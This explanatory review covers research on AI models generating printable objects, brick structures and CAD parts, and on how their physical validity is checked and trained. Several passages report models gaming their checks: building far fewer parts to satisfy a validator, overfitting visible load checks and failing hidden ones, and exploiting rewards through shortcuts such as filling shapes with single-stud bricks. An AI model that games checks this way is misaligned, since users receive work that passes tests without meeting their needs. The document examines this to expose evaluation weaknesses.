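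Ballegeer and Benoit themselves study sheet metal, where a punch presses a flat sheet into a channel called a die to make each bend. The order of bends matters because a side that is already bent can block the punch, and metal that is still flat can hit the die. They generated 20,000 parts by adding one bent side after another, then replayed the bends in steps of 5 degrees to check whether the tools would collide with the part. They tried three positions along each bend and recorded a collision only if all three failed. They also unfolded each part to check for overlaps, because no tool can cut a part from a single sheet if its flat pattern overlaps itself.

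The collision labels assume one punch, one die and the order in which the program added the sides, so another workshop might be able to make some of the parts marked impossible. Ballegeer and Benoit had to generate their failed designs because companies rarely keep the ones they couldn't make.

They then trained neural networks to predict the labels from the finished 3D shape. The better network was right about tool collisions for 76% of parts and about overlaps for 82%, where guessing would give 50%. It made these errors even with the whole shape and only one set of tools to learn, and a rater looking at a picture would have less information.

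### Training a generator to need fewer supports

Wu, Li and Dai (2025), in *From Prompts to Printable Models*, trained TRELLIS to make objects that need less support. Their method, SEG, resembles DSO, but a calculation of support volume takes the place of the drop test. The program marks every triangle that faces downwards within 45 degrees of vertical. (The printed inequality has the opposite sign, presumably by mistake.) From each marked triangle it traces a line straight down until it meets the print bed or another part of the object, and it adds up the volumes in between. The result is the normalized support volume, or NSV:

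NSV = volume of supports / volume of object

An object of 100 cubic centimetres that needs 34 of support has an NSV of 0.34.

Wu and colleagues wrote captions for Thingi10K models with the help of an automatic captioning program, which gave them 9,840 training prompts. TRELLIS generated ten objects for each prompt. Of any two objects from the same prompt, the one with the lower NSV is preferred.

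Ordinary DPO uses only who won. Many of these pairs were nearly tied, while a few differed enormously, and DPO treats a hair's breadth and a landslide alike. Wu and colleagues therefore used a variant called offset DPO:

loss = −log σ( r(w) − r(l) − Δ ), with Δ = α · ln(g)

Here r is the reward implied by the generator's own probabilities, as in DPO, g is the gap in NSV between loser and winner, and α is a setting, which they fixed at 1. With α at 1 and d standing for r(w) − r(l), the formula simplifies to

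loss = ln(1 + g · e^(−d))

At the start of training, d is zero. If the loser needs 3 units more NSV than the winner, the offset is 1.10 and the loss is 1.39. If the gap is 0.1 units, the offset is −2.30 and the loss is 0.10. Ordinary DPO would give both pairs a loss of 0.69. With the offset, the first pair's gradient with respect to d is about eight times as large as the second's.

Wu and colleagues describe the offset as a margin by which the winner should lead. That holds only for gaps above 1, because the logarithm of a smaller number is negative. The average NSV of TRELLIS's objects is well below 1, so much of the benefit probably comes from reducing the influence of nearly tied pairs.

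| Version of TRELLIS | NSV on Thingi10K captions | NSV on a second prompt set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.343 | 0.504 |
| Trained with DPO | 0.310 | 0.432 |
| Trained with DRO | 5.999 | 6.128 |
| Trained with offset DPO (SEG) | 0.176 | 0.222 |

SEG reduced the support needed by 49% on one set and 56% on the other, compared with 10% and 14% for ordinary DPO. DRO, the most successful method for making objects stand, made supports about 17 times larger on the first set. Wu and colleagues attribute this to DRO's lack of a reference model and its use of raw NSV as a reward. The second reason would explain why DRO worked for standing, where each label was yes or no.

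The method is also sensitive to the value of α. With α at 2, NSV rose to 0.516, worse than with no training. Perhaps pairs with large gaps then keep changing the generator until it has drifted too far from its starting point, but the paper doesn't test this.

SEG hardly changed how well the objects matched their prompts. The CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well pictures of an object fit its description, went from 22.13 to 22.01 on the Thingi10K captions. Side-by-side pictures show recognizably the same subjects with fewer overhangs. This is good evidence that SEG didn't ruin the objects' appearance, but the CLIP score would not detect that the generator had filled in a mug.

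NSV wouldn't penalize that either. If a mug has a sealed lid that needs support from inside, filling the cavity lowers NSV both by removing the support and by increasing the object's volume. Even if the supports stay the same, doubling an object's volume halves its NSV. It would therefore help to know the total plastic used, including supports.

The calculation also assumes that users print each object upright. An upright T scores badly, but turning it over solves the problem, so people who already choose a good orientation may save less than half. Wu and colleagues printed several pairs of objects on a home printer, and their photographs show dense supports under the original versions and self-supporting shapes from SEG.

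### Predicting the next brick

Building with toy bricks is a manufacturing process with unusually clear rules. The parts come in fixed sizes, two bricks can't occupy the same space, and studs hold them together with limited force. *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text* (Pun, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes BrickGPT, a Carnegie Mellon University system that uses these rules to check designs while a model generates them. The system was first released as LegoGPT.

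BrickGPT is a small language model that writes a list of bricks. The line "2x4 (5,6,0)" places a 2-by-4 brick at position 5, 6 on the bottom layer. The model works from bottom to top in a 20 × 20 × 20 grid, choosing each brick based on the prompt and all the bricks already placed. It has eight kinds of brick, all rectangular.

Pun and colleagues trained their system on more than 47,000 brick models that had passed a stability test. The models covered 21 categories of objects, including chairs, cars and guitars. GPT-4o wrote the captions from pictures, and its instructions included "Focus on form over function." A caption for a bench therefore describes a flat surface and an upright back, and any information about whether the bench holds together has to come from another source.

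Some of it comes from a quick check on every new brick, which must be one of the eight kinds, lie inside the grid and not overlap an earlier brick. If a brick fails, the model generates another. This is called rejection sampling, and it adds little computation because most bricks pass.

The slower check covers the whole structure. Each brick feels its own weight, pushes from its neighbours, and friction where studs grip. For a brick to stay put, the forces on it must add up to zero, and so must the torques, which would otherwise turn it:

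ΣF = 0 and Σ(L × F) = 0

where L is the lever arm of each force. A solver looks for a set of forces that balances every brick while relying on friction as little as possible. Each brick then gets a score

s = (F_T − D) / F_T

where D is the largest friction force that the brick needs at any connection, and F_T is the most that a connection can supply, set at 0.98 newtons, or about the weight of 100 grams. A brick that needs 0.49 newtons scores 0.5. If the forces can't balance, or D is larger than F_T, the score is 0 and the structure will fail there.

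Pun and colleagues run this test only after the model finishes a design. Testing after every brick would be slow and would rule out many good designs. For instance, a brick on the underside of a tabletop hangs in mid-air until a brick in the next layer joins it to the rest.

If the finished design fails, the system rolls back. Suppose the design has 120 bricks, and numbers 70 and 95 score 0. The system deletes number 70 and everything after it, then tests the remaining 69. If those are unstable too, it deletes more. Once the remaining bricks are stable, the model continues from there. The system allows up to 100 rollbacks.

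Pun and colleagues tested three versions on 250 prompts:

| Version | Valid bricks throughout | Stable | Average brick score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No checks | 37.2% | 12.8% | 0.956 |
| Rejection of invalid bricks | 100% | 24.0% | 0.947 |
| Rejection and rollback | 100% | 98.8% | 0.996 |

Imitating stable examples was not enough, since only 32 of the 250 unchecked designs were stable. The last column shows why an average is a poor guide to a design's stability. Without rollback, the average brick scored 0.947, yet three-quarters of the designs would have failed, because one bad brick is enough to make a whole design fail.

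Rollback is more efficient than starting again. If each fresh attempt had a 24% chance of being stable, a user would need about 16 attempts to reach the same success rate. The median design needed 2 rollbacks and took 41 seconds in all. Designs matched the prompt about equally well before and after rollback, with CLIP scores of 0.322 and 0.324.

The 98.8% comes from the same force calculation that decides when to roll back, so an error in that calculation would affect both. The physical builds are the independent evidence. Two robot arms assembled some of the designs after another program reordered the bricks so that each stage would hold, and people built others by hand. The paper shows photographs of these builds but gives no count of attempts or failures. The models are attached to a baseplate, so a top-heavy model can pass the force calculation even if it would fail a drop test.

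### Preventing failures and catching them

SEG makes objects with large supports less common, but no step checks the particular object a user receives. BrickGPT checks every design, and the time this takes depends on how often the model makes mistakes. Later work on bricks has tried training alone, checks alone, and both together.

In *Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) moved the checks into training. Their model, STABLE, takes a target shape as input and was first trained to imitate stable brick structures. At that stage its designs overlapped the target well (0.81 out of 1), but every one contained colliding bricks. They then had it generate several designs per shape and reinforced the better ones. The reward covered collisions, likeness to the target, connections between bricks, and interlocking, meaning that a brick rests on at least two bricks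 below it.

After this training, 99% of STABLE's designs were free of collisions and the overlap was 0.91. STABLE took 58 seconds per design, compared with 895 for BrickGPT with rollback on the same computers and shapes. This 15-fold difference may not hold elsewhere, as BrickGPT took a median of 41 seconds in its makers' own test. STABLE also leaves mistakes in its finished designs, 1% of which had collisions. Only 49% were fully connected, although the separate pieces of the others may each stand on the baseplate.

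The rewards had to cover structure explicitly. When Xu and colleagues left out the rewards for connection and interlocking, likeness to the target rose to 0.98, the highest of any version, so these designs would have looked the best from outside. The model achieved this by filling the shape with 1-by-1 bricks, hardly any of which interlocked. It used 387 bricks on average instead of 217.

*BrickAnything* (Ni, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches. On 500 shapes for which an older method had failed, rollback raised the share of stable designs from 72.0% to 82.4%. Overlap with the target fell from 0.597 to 0.573, so rollback seems to have made the designs less faithful. Some of that drop may not reflect a real loss, because Ni and colleagues measured overlap only on stable designs, and rollback probably added the more difficult shapes to that group.

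They then trained the model with DPO, on pairs ranked by both stability and likeness. They multiplied each pair's loss by the gap in reward, which is another way to make clear wins count for more. On the difficult shapes, stability rose slightly to 83.4% and overlap recovered to 0.586. The fairest comparison is on 500 easier shapes, where every design was stable with or without DPO. On these, DPO raised overlap from 0.751 to 0.788, and the check triggered about 15% fewer rollbacks.

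With stronger models, developers may be able to skip the special training. *BrickWright* (Pun, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives general-purpose AI agents a toolkit for placing bricks and a validator that lists collisions and floating parts. The agent uses the list to repair its design, which can preserve more of the design than a rollback would. On 512 prompts, GPT-6 Astra alone produced valid builds 69% of the time, and the much weaker GPT-6 Luna did so 9% of the time. With BrickWright, both reached 100%. Astra's average cost per build rose only from $1.21 to $1.28.

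A weak agent can satisfy a validator by attempting less. When Luna had the validator but not the tools for placing bricks, 99.6% of its builds were valid, but they averaged 7 parts instead of 27. They scored 0.33 for matching the prompt, half of what Luna scored with no help. BrickGPT had a similar problem on these prompts, many of which lie outside its 21 categories. Its builds were valid 99% of the time but scored 0.07 for matching the prompt.

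The perfect scores also depend on what the validator covers. It accepts a build if all the parts are real and none collide or float, but it doesn't calculate forces or check that the parts can be assembled in some order. A tall crane hanging from a single stud could pass, though BrickGPT's force test might reject it.

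## Mechanical parts that look right: testing CAD models in layers

Toy bricks come in fixed sizes, but the designer of a machine part chooses every dimension and often changes some later, so engineers usually work with a CAD program instead of a mesh. The program builds the part from named dimensions and a series of operations, such as drawing a circle, extending it into a cylinder and cutting holes. When someone changes a dimension and reruns the program, it should produce a correct new part.

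Suppose a program builds a pipe flange, a flat ring that bolts one pipe to another. The ring has a radius of 60 millimetres, and the bolt holes lie on a circle with a radius of 45. A good program states the two numbers separately, while a bad one calculates the bolt circle's radius as the ring's radius minus 15. Both produce the same flange, so neither a picture nor a measurement would reveal the difference. But if an engineer shrinks the ring's radius to 55 millimetres, the bad program moves the bolt holes inwards to 40, and they no longer line up with the holes on the other pipe.

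CAD programs can go wrong in other ways too. An edit can damage a feature that should have stayed the same, two parts may not fit together, or a part may bend too far under load. Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera (2026), in *CADEngBench*, tested for all of these. They asked eight AI models to write programs for 300 parts in CadQuery, a Python library for CAD. In separate tasks, the models edited existing versions of the same parts and worked out how pairs of other parts join together. Pooled over the eight models, the results were:

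| Test | Passed | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The program runs and makes a valid solid | 1,030 of 2,400 | 43% |
| The solid also meets the stated requirements and manufacturing rules | 432 of 2,400 | 18% |
| The part responds correctly when a dimension changes | 699 of 2,330 | 30% |
| An edit to an existing part works and leaves the rest intact | 1,539 of 2,330 | 66% |
| The part behaves under load like the reference part | 593 of 1,809 | 33% |
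| The joint between two parts is right in every respect | 110 of 960 | 11.5% |

### Valid solids and working dimensions

To count as valid, a solid had to survive export to a standard CAD file and re-import. Singh and colleagues then measured its overall size and the number, diameter, depth and position of its holes. They also checked it against three manufacturing rules: no wall thinner than 1 millimetre, no hole narrower than 2 millimetres, and no hole deeper than eight times its diameter. Of the valid solids, 58% failed at least one requirement or rule.

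The rules are the same for every material and machine, although a 1-millimetre wall would be too thin for many metal castings. Singh and colleagues present the rules as general screens and don't claim that a part that passes can be manufactured. For instance, no rule covers whether a cutter can reach each feature.

The next test would catch the bad flange program. The software reruns each program with several values of one dimension, including the smallest and largest allowed. Each time, the program must produce a valid solid, the named feature must change as it should, and certain other features must stay the same. *MIRAGE-CAD* (2026) notes that few evaluations test whether a program's parameters really control the shape. One of Gemini 3 Flash's programs passed the earlier tests and had a parameter that was supposed to set the size of a bevelled edge. Singh and colleagues tried six values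 and got the same solid every time.

A part can pass this test and still be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote 120 programs with a working dimension but only 85 that met all the requirements, so at least 35 programs had a working dimension but failed at least one requirement.

The models were much better at editing a part that already worked. Their success depended on how closely the feature was tied to the rest of the part. If the design history added one independent body, 247 of 248 edits succeeded. If it involved joins, cuts or several bodies, the success rate was between 40% and 46%. The edits were also small, and for nearly half the parts the model only had to find the right number in a list and replace it.

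### How finite element analysis works

Take an aluminium bar 100 millimetres long and 10 by 10 millimetres across, with one end fixed and a force of 1,000 newtons pulling on the other. Divide it into two elements of 50 millimetres. Each acts like a spring with stiffness

k = E · A / L

where E describes how stiff the material is (70,000 newtons per square millimetre for aluminium), A is the cross-section and L is the length of the element. Here k is 140,000 newtons per millimetre, so each element stretches by about 0.007 millimetres and the end of the bar moves by 0.014. The stress is the force divided by the cross-section, which is 10 newtons per square millimetre, or 10 megapascals (MPa).

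Nobody needs a computer for a plain bar. A bracket with holes and corners is harder because stress concentrates around them. The software therefore fills the part with thousands of small tetrahedra, combines their stiffnesses in one large matrix K, and solves

K · u = F

where F lists the forces on the corners of the elements and u lists how far each corner moves. The stress in each element follows from those movements.

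Singh and colleagues ran this analysis on generated versions of 164 parts and on the corresponding reference parts, with the same material, supports and loads. They pulled 89 of the parts lengthwise, bent 31 with a sideways force, and accelerated 44 while holding them at their mountings. The main quantities they compared were the stress and the largest movement. For parts under a pull or a sideways force, each quantity q had to satisfy

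|ln(q of generated part / q of reference part)| ≤ ln 1.25

so a generated part with 1.2 times the reference stress would pass, and one with 1.3 times would fail.

One of their examples is a flange whose program, like the bad one above, ties the bolt circle and the base of a cone to the flange's radius. The analysis ran without trouble at every radius, but at the smallest, the stress was 3.43 MPa, compared with 1.15 MPa in the reference part.

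The stress in both flanges was far below the assigned material's limit of 125 MPa, so the analysis had exposed a wrong dependency in the program rather than a weak part. Comparison with the reference would also have failed a flange with half the reference stress, even though lower stress is usually better. Agreement with the reference is therefore good evidence that the program builds the intended design, but weaker evidence about whether the part is strong enough. Singh and colleagues also set absolute limits on stress and movement, but they chose the loads themselves because the original files did not record the real ones.

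A finished analysis was a poor sign that a part was good. Of 1,809 attempts, 554 finished the analysis but produced a part that broke a limit or disagreed with the reference, which is nearly half of all the analyses that finished. In another 573, the software couldn't divide the part into elements or find where to apply the supports and loads. The solver itself failed in only 5. Changing the dimension from its default value changed the verdict in 22 of 435 cases, or about 5%, which is less often than the flange example might suggest.

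### Joints and motion

For the joint task, the models received two separate parts and a numbered list of their faces and edges. They had to name the surfaces that meet, the type of joint, and its position and direction. A physics simulator then pushed and twisted the parts to test whether the joint allowed the right movements and blocked the others. A door hinge, for example, should turn but not slide.

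The model's first answer named the right surfaces for 542 of 960 requests. Only 143 of those answers also had the right type of joint with the parts in the right roles, and 110 passed every test. Most of the errors in answers with the right surfaces were about how the parts should move, which a still picture of the assembled parts may not show.

Some designs that failed may have been acceptable, because the reference data record only the joints designers used, not every joint that would work. Two rigidly connected parts, for example, often have several flat faces that could meet. A pass also doesn't show that real parts would move without jamming, because the simulator treated each joint as ideal and collisions alone did not affect the score.

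### What 95.9% on BenchCAD means

These results are already dated. The eight models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. Each model had one attempt per task, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set to a minimum, and could not run its program and fix the errors. Engineers who use AI for CAD today would normally let a model retry, reason step by step, and debug its program.

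Newer models have improved very quickly on BenchCAD, the collection that supplied 159 of the 300 parts. It contains 17,900 parts in 106 families. According to *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model must infer a part's dimensions and choose suitable operations as well as recognize its outer shape. *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the best scores rose from the low 20s to 95.9% in about eight months, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the lead. Each model looked at rotating views of 106 parts and wrote programs to rebuild them.

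The score measures how closely the rebuilt shape matches the original. According to BenchCAD's developers, it comes from voxel overlap, with no AI judge. Software divides space into small cubes (voxels) and computes

overlap = cubes that both parts fill / cubes that either part fills

A steel plate measuring 100 by 100 by 10 millimetres needs four 6-millimetre bolt holes. If a model leaves out all four, nobody can bolt the plate to anything, but its overlap with the correct shape is still about 0.99. The grid has 64 cubes per side, like the one in TRELLIS, so an error of half a millimetre may not register on a part this size.

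A score of 95.9% therefore shows that Astra is very good at reconstructing a part it has seen, but not whether changing a dimension would work or whether Astra could design a part it hasn't seen. A blog post on *BenchCAD* (2026) calls editing the models' weakest area, whereas editing was the easier task for Singh and colleagues' models. The difference may come from the edits, because the hardest ones in BenchCAD require rebuilding several blocks of code.

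The developers have since made the benchmark harder. Stevenson (2026), in *BenchCAD’s Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future*, reports that version 2.1 includes wiring circuit boards and rebuilding parts and assemblies from engineering drawings. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.835 with tools, nearly double the 0.444 of Fable 5.1.

### Requirements written as tests

Comparing a part with a reference penalizes good designs that differ from it. A request for a table with four legs, for example, leaves the thickness of the legs open. In *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests*, Mallis, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by having a language model turn each request into about 15 short programs that measure the solid. A disk with four round holes should have five cylindrical faces, one for the rim and one for each hole. One generated disk had eight because the holes had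 broken through the edge and become open notches, cutting the rim into four pieces.

To find out how thorough the tests were, Mallis and colleagues had language models introduce faults into correct parts, for instance by moving a hole. They used some of the faulty parts to improve the tests and set others aside to check the result. The improvements raised the detection rate on the faults set aside from 55% to 73% for vague requests and from 64% to 79% for detailed ones. The same model wrote the tests and invented those faults, so it may have overlooked the same things both times.

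Five experts then judged whether 125 generated parts matched their requests. Mallis and colleagues measured how often each automatic score would rank a part that the majority accepted above one that it rejected, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Automatic score | Agreement with the experts |
| --- | --- |
| CADTests | 0.85 |
| AI judge looking at pictures | 0.68 |
| Chamfer distance to a reference part | 0.67 |
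| CLIP score | 0.59 |

The experts agreed only moderately with one another, which limits how closely any score could match their judgments. They also judged whether the part matched the request, not whether it would work.

Testing also helped the models produce better parts. Mallis and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 pictures of its own parts, but the share that passed every test hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate rose from 58% to 62.5% on detailed requests and from 71.5% to 81% on vague ones when it wrote and ran its own tests and printed measurements as it went.

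A revised version of *MUSE* extends the idea to objects with several parts, such as chairs. Each specification lists the components, which ones connect and how, and the allowed gap. If a leg ends in a tongue 20 millimetres wide and the slot in the seat is 20.3 millimetres wide, software can measure the 0.3-millimetre gap directly from the solid. GPT-6 Astra's programs ran for 99% of the 106 designs but passed all the checks for only 58%.

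The average error in the gaps can be misleading because it covers only the connections that software could match and measure. MiniMax M2.7, a much weaker model, had the smallest error of any model, even though it made hardly any correct connections.

In the last check in *MUSE*, an AI model judges from drawings whether the object has what it needs for its intended use and looks stable. On 20 designs, the scores of the best AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a correlation of 0.84 with the average of four human raters' scores. The human raters also worked from pictures, so this agreement suggests that the AI can stand in for a person looking at a chair, but not that either can tell whether the chair will hold someone. McCarthy, a researcher at Autodesk, reports less encouraging results for edited parts, where neither AI judges nor geometric measures correlated strongly with CAD experts' ratings.

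### Current models on dimensions, mechanisms and loads

Nobody seems to have published results for the newest models on all the tests that Singh and colleagues used, but several later benchmarks cover parts of them. Chen, Xia and Mao (2026), in *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, give each part one score for its shape, g, and another for its named dimensions, s, and combine them as

score = 2gs / (g + s)

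so that a zero for either gives zero overall. On one connector, two AI systems got all 44 dimensions right but scored only 0.265 for shape, which made 0.42 overall.

By 24 September 2026 the best system, Claude Opus 5.5 working as an agent, averaged 61% over 100 tasks. It scored 85% at rebuilding parts from engineering drawings. No system scored above 44% at building a part from a description and then building an edited version of it. A 1% error in volume earns no credit for volume, and ten wrong dimensions reduce the total to zero, so many of the low-scoring parts may need only modest repairs.

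Mechanisms are a harder test because their parts have to move together. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Actually Work?*, asked AI agents to design 46 mechanisms, from clamps to alarm clocks, and tested them in a physics simulator. How well GPT-6 Astra did depended heavily on the support it had:

| Support during the design | Mechanisms that worked |
| --- | --- |
| Written requirements only | 1 of 46 |
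| A simulator to use as it liked | 8 of 46 |
| Tests of every required function, with details of each failure | 22 of 46 |
| The same tests, but no pictures of the design | 20 of 46 |

Results changed little without the pictures but a lot without the function tests. With only the simulator, Astra tested a clock's timekeeping and alarm striker separately, but never ran the full sequence of setting, triggering and stopping the alarm. The finished clock's hour wheel overlapped the alarm lever. In another run, Claude Fable 5.1 designed a gripper that passed a short test. The full test required two grips, and the object tipped over after the first release, so the gripper missed it on the second. Fable widened the pads and the support, and the second grip then held.

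With the full tests, 34 of the 46 tasks were solved by at least one of four leading models. Fable, the strongest of the four, solved only 5 of the 15 most complex tasks. These results all come from simulation, although Zhang, Huang and colleagues also printed a few of the mechanisms and filmed them working.

The latest results on loads are in *CADAgentBench* (Wu, 2026), published on 3 December. The best of 11 AI agents scored 75% over 200 tasks, which included designing parts to carry loads. The agents could run a structural analysis while they worked, but a separate program graded the finished parts with load checks that the agents hadn't seen. Their designs tended to fit the visible checks too closely and fail the hidden ones. For example, an agent that keeps trimming a shelf bracket until it only just holds a downward load may leave it too thin to survive a knock from the side.

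## Training CAD generators on engineering checks

The agents in *CADAgentBench* could run structural analyses while they designed, but this takes time for every new part. Developers can instead run the analyses during training, as DSO did with its drop test, so that the generator needs no simulator afterwards. Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small language models this way in *PhyCAD*. The results depended heavily on how they combined the checks into one reward. With one method, a model wrote valid solids more often than before but met all the requirements less often.

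### Design tasks without dimensions

Cui and colleagues started from a public collection of about 110,000 CadQuery programs. For each part, their software automatically found the two surfaces whose centres are farthest apart, fixed the part at one end, and pulled at the other with 100 kilonewtons, about the weight of ten tonnes. Finite element analysis (FEA) then computed the stress and the largest movement. 77,067 parts got through this process, and each became a design task.

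The prompt describes the shape but leaves out the original dimensions. One example asks for a cylinder with a curved profile and two rounded blocks beside it, as a single steel solid with these limits:

- width and depth between 25 and 50 centimetres, and height between 50 and 100
- no point moves more than 6.3 micrometres under the load
- stress of at most 3.9 MPa
- mass of at most 270 kilograms

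The model has to write a program for a part that meets every limit and is as light as possible. Each size range runs from one power of two to the next, in metres. The other limits are the original part's values plus 10%, rounded up. The original part therefore always meets the limits, and the model can look for a lighter one.

### Four levels and a ranking

An automatic verifier runs each program, checks the solid's overall size and required features, and then applies FEA. It assigns one of four levels:

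- Level 0: the program doesn't produce a valid solid.
- Level 1: the solid is valid, but its size or features are wrong.
- Level 2: size and features are right, but the analysis fails or the part exceeds a limit on stress, movement or mass.
- Level 3: the part meets every requirement.

The stress figure leaves out the most stressed 1% of the material. This makes the check more consistent, because the highest stress in a simulation depends strongly on how the software divides up the part. But cracks often start at small, highly stressed spots, which the check can miss.

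The models first learned to imitate 11,024 reference programs. Cui and colleagues then used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to the same prompt and training favours the better ones. Here the model wrote four programs per task, and each received a number called its advantage. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

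Cui and colleagues compute the advantage as

A = λ_L · (L − average L) + λ_w · R

where L is the program's level and the average is over the four programs. R is its average rank among programs at the same level, from −1 for the worst to 1 for the best. The weights λ_L and λ_w determine how much the level and the rank count.

The ranking uses different criteria at each level. At level 2 it compares how close the parts come to meeting the limits on stress, movement and mass. A part within a limit scores 1, however far below the limit it is, and a part with 5 MPa of stress against a limit of 4 MPa scores 0.8. At level 3 the ranking favors low mass and some safety margin on stress and movement, with no credit for margins above 10%.

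Suppose program i is at a higher level than program j. The average level is the same for both, so it cancels when one advantage is subtracted from the other:

A_i − A_j = λ_L · (L_i − L_j) + λ_w · (R_i − R_j)

The levels differ by at least 1. The ranks differ by at most 2, which happens when i is the worst at its level and j is the best at its own. The gap is therefore at least λ_L − 2λ_w, and i stays ahead whenever λ_L is more than twice λ_w. Cui and colleagues used λ_L = 1.0 and λ_w = 0.25, so the gap is at least 0.5.

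In a group with two programs at level 3 and two at level 2, the average level is 2.5:

| Program | Level | Rank at that level | Advantage, λ_w = 0.25 | Advantage, λ_w = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Second | 3 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.10 |
| Fourth | 2 | −1 | −0.75 | −1.10 |

With the larger rank weight, training would discourage the second program, which meets every requirement, and encourage the third, which doesn't.

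The guarantee covers only programs at different levels. Within a level, doing well on one criterion can make up for doing badly on another, and ranks don't reflect the size of a difference. At level 2, a part with ten times the permitted stress but acceptable mass and movement would outrank a part that missed all three limits by 1%.

### When a flat reward backfires

Cui and colleagues compared this ordered reward with a flat one, which combines the scores without levels. Both runs started from the same model, Qwen2.5-3B, after it had learned to imitate the reference programs. The table shows the percentage of designs that passed each test:

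| Training | Valid solid | Within size range | Analysis completed | All physical limits | Every requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 90.07 | 65.16 | 86.45 | 25.32 | 21.76 |
| Flat reward | 98.40 | 60.90 | 83.60 | 23.40 | 18.80 |
| Ordered reward | 98.55 | 88.50 | 96.32 | 40.94 | 39.49 |

The ordered reward nearly doubled the share of designs that met every requirement, while the flat reward reduced it. A developer who tracked only valid solids would have thought the two rewards equally good.

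The fall from 21.76% to 18.80% is less certain than it looks in the table. The test set has 3,373 tasks, but two of the five flat-reward percentages don't match any whole number of tasks out of 3,373, while all five match whole numbers out of 1,000. Cui and colleagues may have tested the flat-reward version on a smaller sample. If so, chance could explain a good part of the fall, though not the 20-point gap between the two rewards.

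Their explanation is that high marks on some requirements compensate for a low mark on another, as when the pretty mug that leaked won on average marks. Suppose a flat reward gives up to one mark each for size, stiffness and lightness. A bar that meets every requirement gets 1, 0.6 and 0.5, for a total of 2.1. A second bar is 20% too short and gets only 0.8 for size. But being shorter also makes it stiffer and lighter, so it gets 0.8 and 0.7 for those and wins with 2.3. Under the ordered reward, the second bar couldn't get past level 1. The flat reward did lower the share of designs within the size range, which fits this explanation, but Cui and colleagues don't describe what the failed designs looked like.

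*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies two related problems with summed rewards in language-model training. First, ordinary GRPO divides the reward differences within a group by their spread, which can erase information about their size. If two answers score 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. Scores of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, so satisfying two requirements is rewarded no more than satisfying one. The level term in PhyCAD has no such division, so a lead of two levels counts twice as much as a lead of one.

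The second problem is that a model tends to pursue the easiest goal, even when the developer gives a harder one more weight. Producing a valid solid is much easier than satisfying three physical limits, and validity was the only measure in the table that the flat reward improved. Liu and colleagues recommend giving the easy reward only when the answer also does well enough on the hard goal. PhyCAD does the reverse, counting a part's stress and mass only after the part passes the easier checks. Both methods stop a model from earning reward on easy goals in place of hard ones.

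It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the levels alone. The ordered reward also uses ranks and separate criteria at each level, and the paper doesn't list the weights in the flat reward. A better-weighted sum might have done less harm.

Training on one kind of requirement at a time helped only a little. After a stage that rewarded geometry, 22.86% of designs met every requirement, and a further stage on physical limits raised this to 27.63%. Adding the ordered reward after both stages raised it to 42.01%. This was slightly better than using the ordered reward from the start, but the extra stages required much more compute.

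### Small trained models against large untrained ones

The ordered reward helped all five small models that Cui and colleagues trained. They also gave the same tasks to three much larger models. These are the percentages of designs that met every requirement:

| Model | No special training | After imitation | After the ordered reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.12 | 37.36 | 58.05 |
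| Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 36.64 | 55.71 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.18 | 28.73 | 44.56 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 0.56 | 26.33 | 41.65 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.00 | 21.76 | 39.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.51 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Ascend | 9.28 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.29 | – | – |

The small models clearly learned a lot, but the table doesn't show that they are better engineers than Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The large models received only the prompt, with no practice on similar tasks and no way to run their programs or see a simulation. The small models had practised on tens of thousands of tasks with the same load and steel, and limits set by the same formula. Before that training, they were far behind the large models.

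Some of the large models' failures may have had little to do with engineering. Only 62% of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs produced a valid solid, compared with 98% in *ConCAD* (Zhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), where the same model rebuilt parts from pictures. The tasks differ, but the gap suggests that letting the model run its programs and correct errors would have helped considerably.

About half of Claude Opus 5's designs met the stress limit and nearly half met the movement limit, but only 8.42% met both of these and the mass limit. Many were probably too heavy. A designer who can't test a part has good reason to add material, but in these tasks the added material often puts the design over the mass limit.

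The small models write a short program in one go, which is a practical advantage for someone who needs thousands of parts. The user would still have to test each design, since even the best model failed 42% of the tasks. If every attempt by Qwen2.5-3B had the same 39.49% chance of success, generating four designs per task would produce at least one that passed for 87% of tasks. The real figure is probably lower, because repeated attempts at a hard task are all likely to fail.

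### What the limits in PhyCAD represent

The physical limits are based on the original parts rather than on how the parts would be used. Ordinary structural steel doesn't start to deform permanently until about 250 MPa, more than sixty times the limit in the example above, so a part with 10 MPa of stress would fail the task and still be safe. Passing shows that a part is nearly as stiff and as light as the original, or better, but not that the original was a sensible design for a ten-tonne pull, which its designer probably never had in mind.

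The wide size ranges may also allow a shortcut. If the original is a plain bar 80 centimetres long, the permitted range is 50 to 100 centimetres. A 50-centimetre bar of the same thickness has the same stress, and it stretches and weighs 37.5% less. It passes every check and looks like an excellent solution, but it can't bridge an 80-centimetre gap. Cui and colleagues suggest adding exact local dimensions in future work, which would prevent this.

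Cui and colleagues also acknowledge that the prompts include little about the wider design intent and that every part is made of the same steel. Each part carries a steady pull along one axis, so the training doesn't cover sideways loads, heat or repeated use. The test uses the same verifier as the training, and the researchers don't report building any of the parts or checking them with a different simulator.

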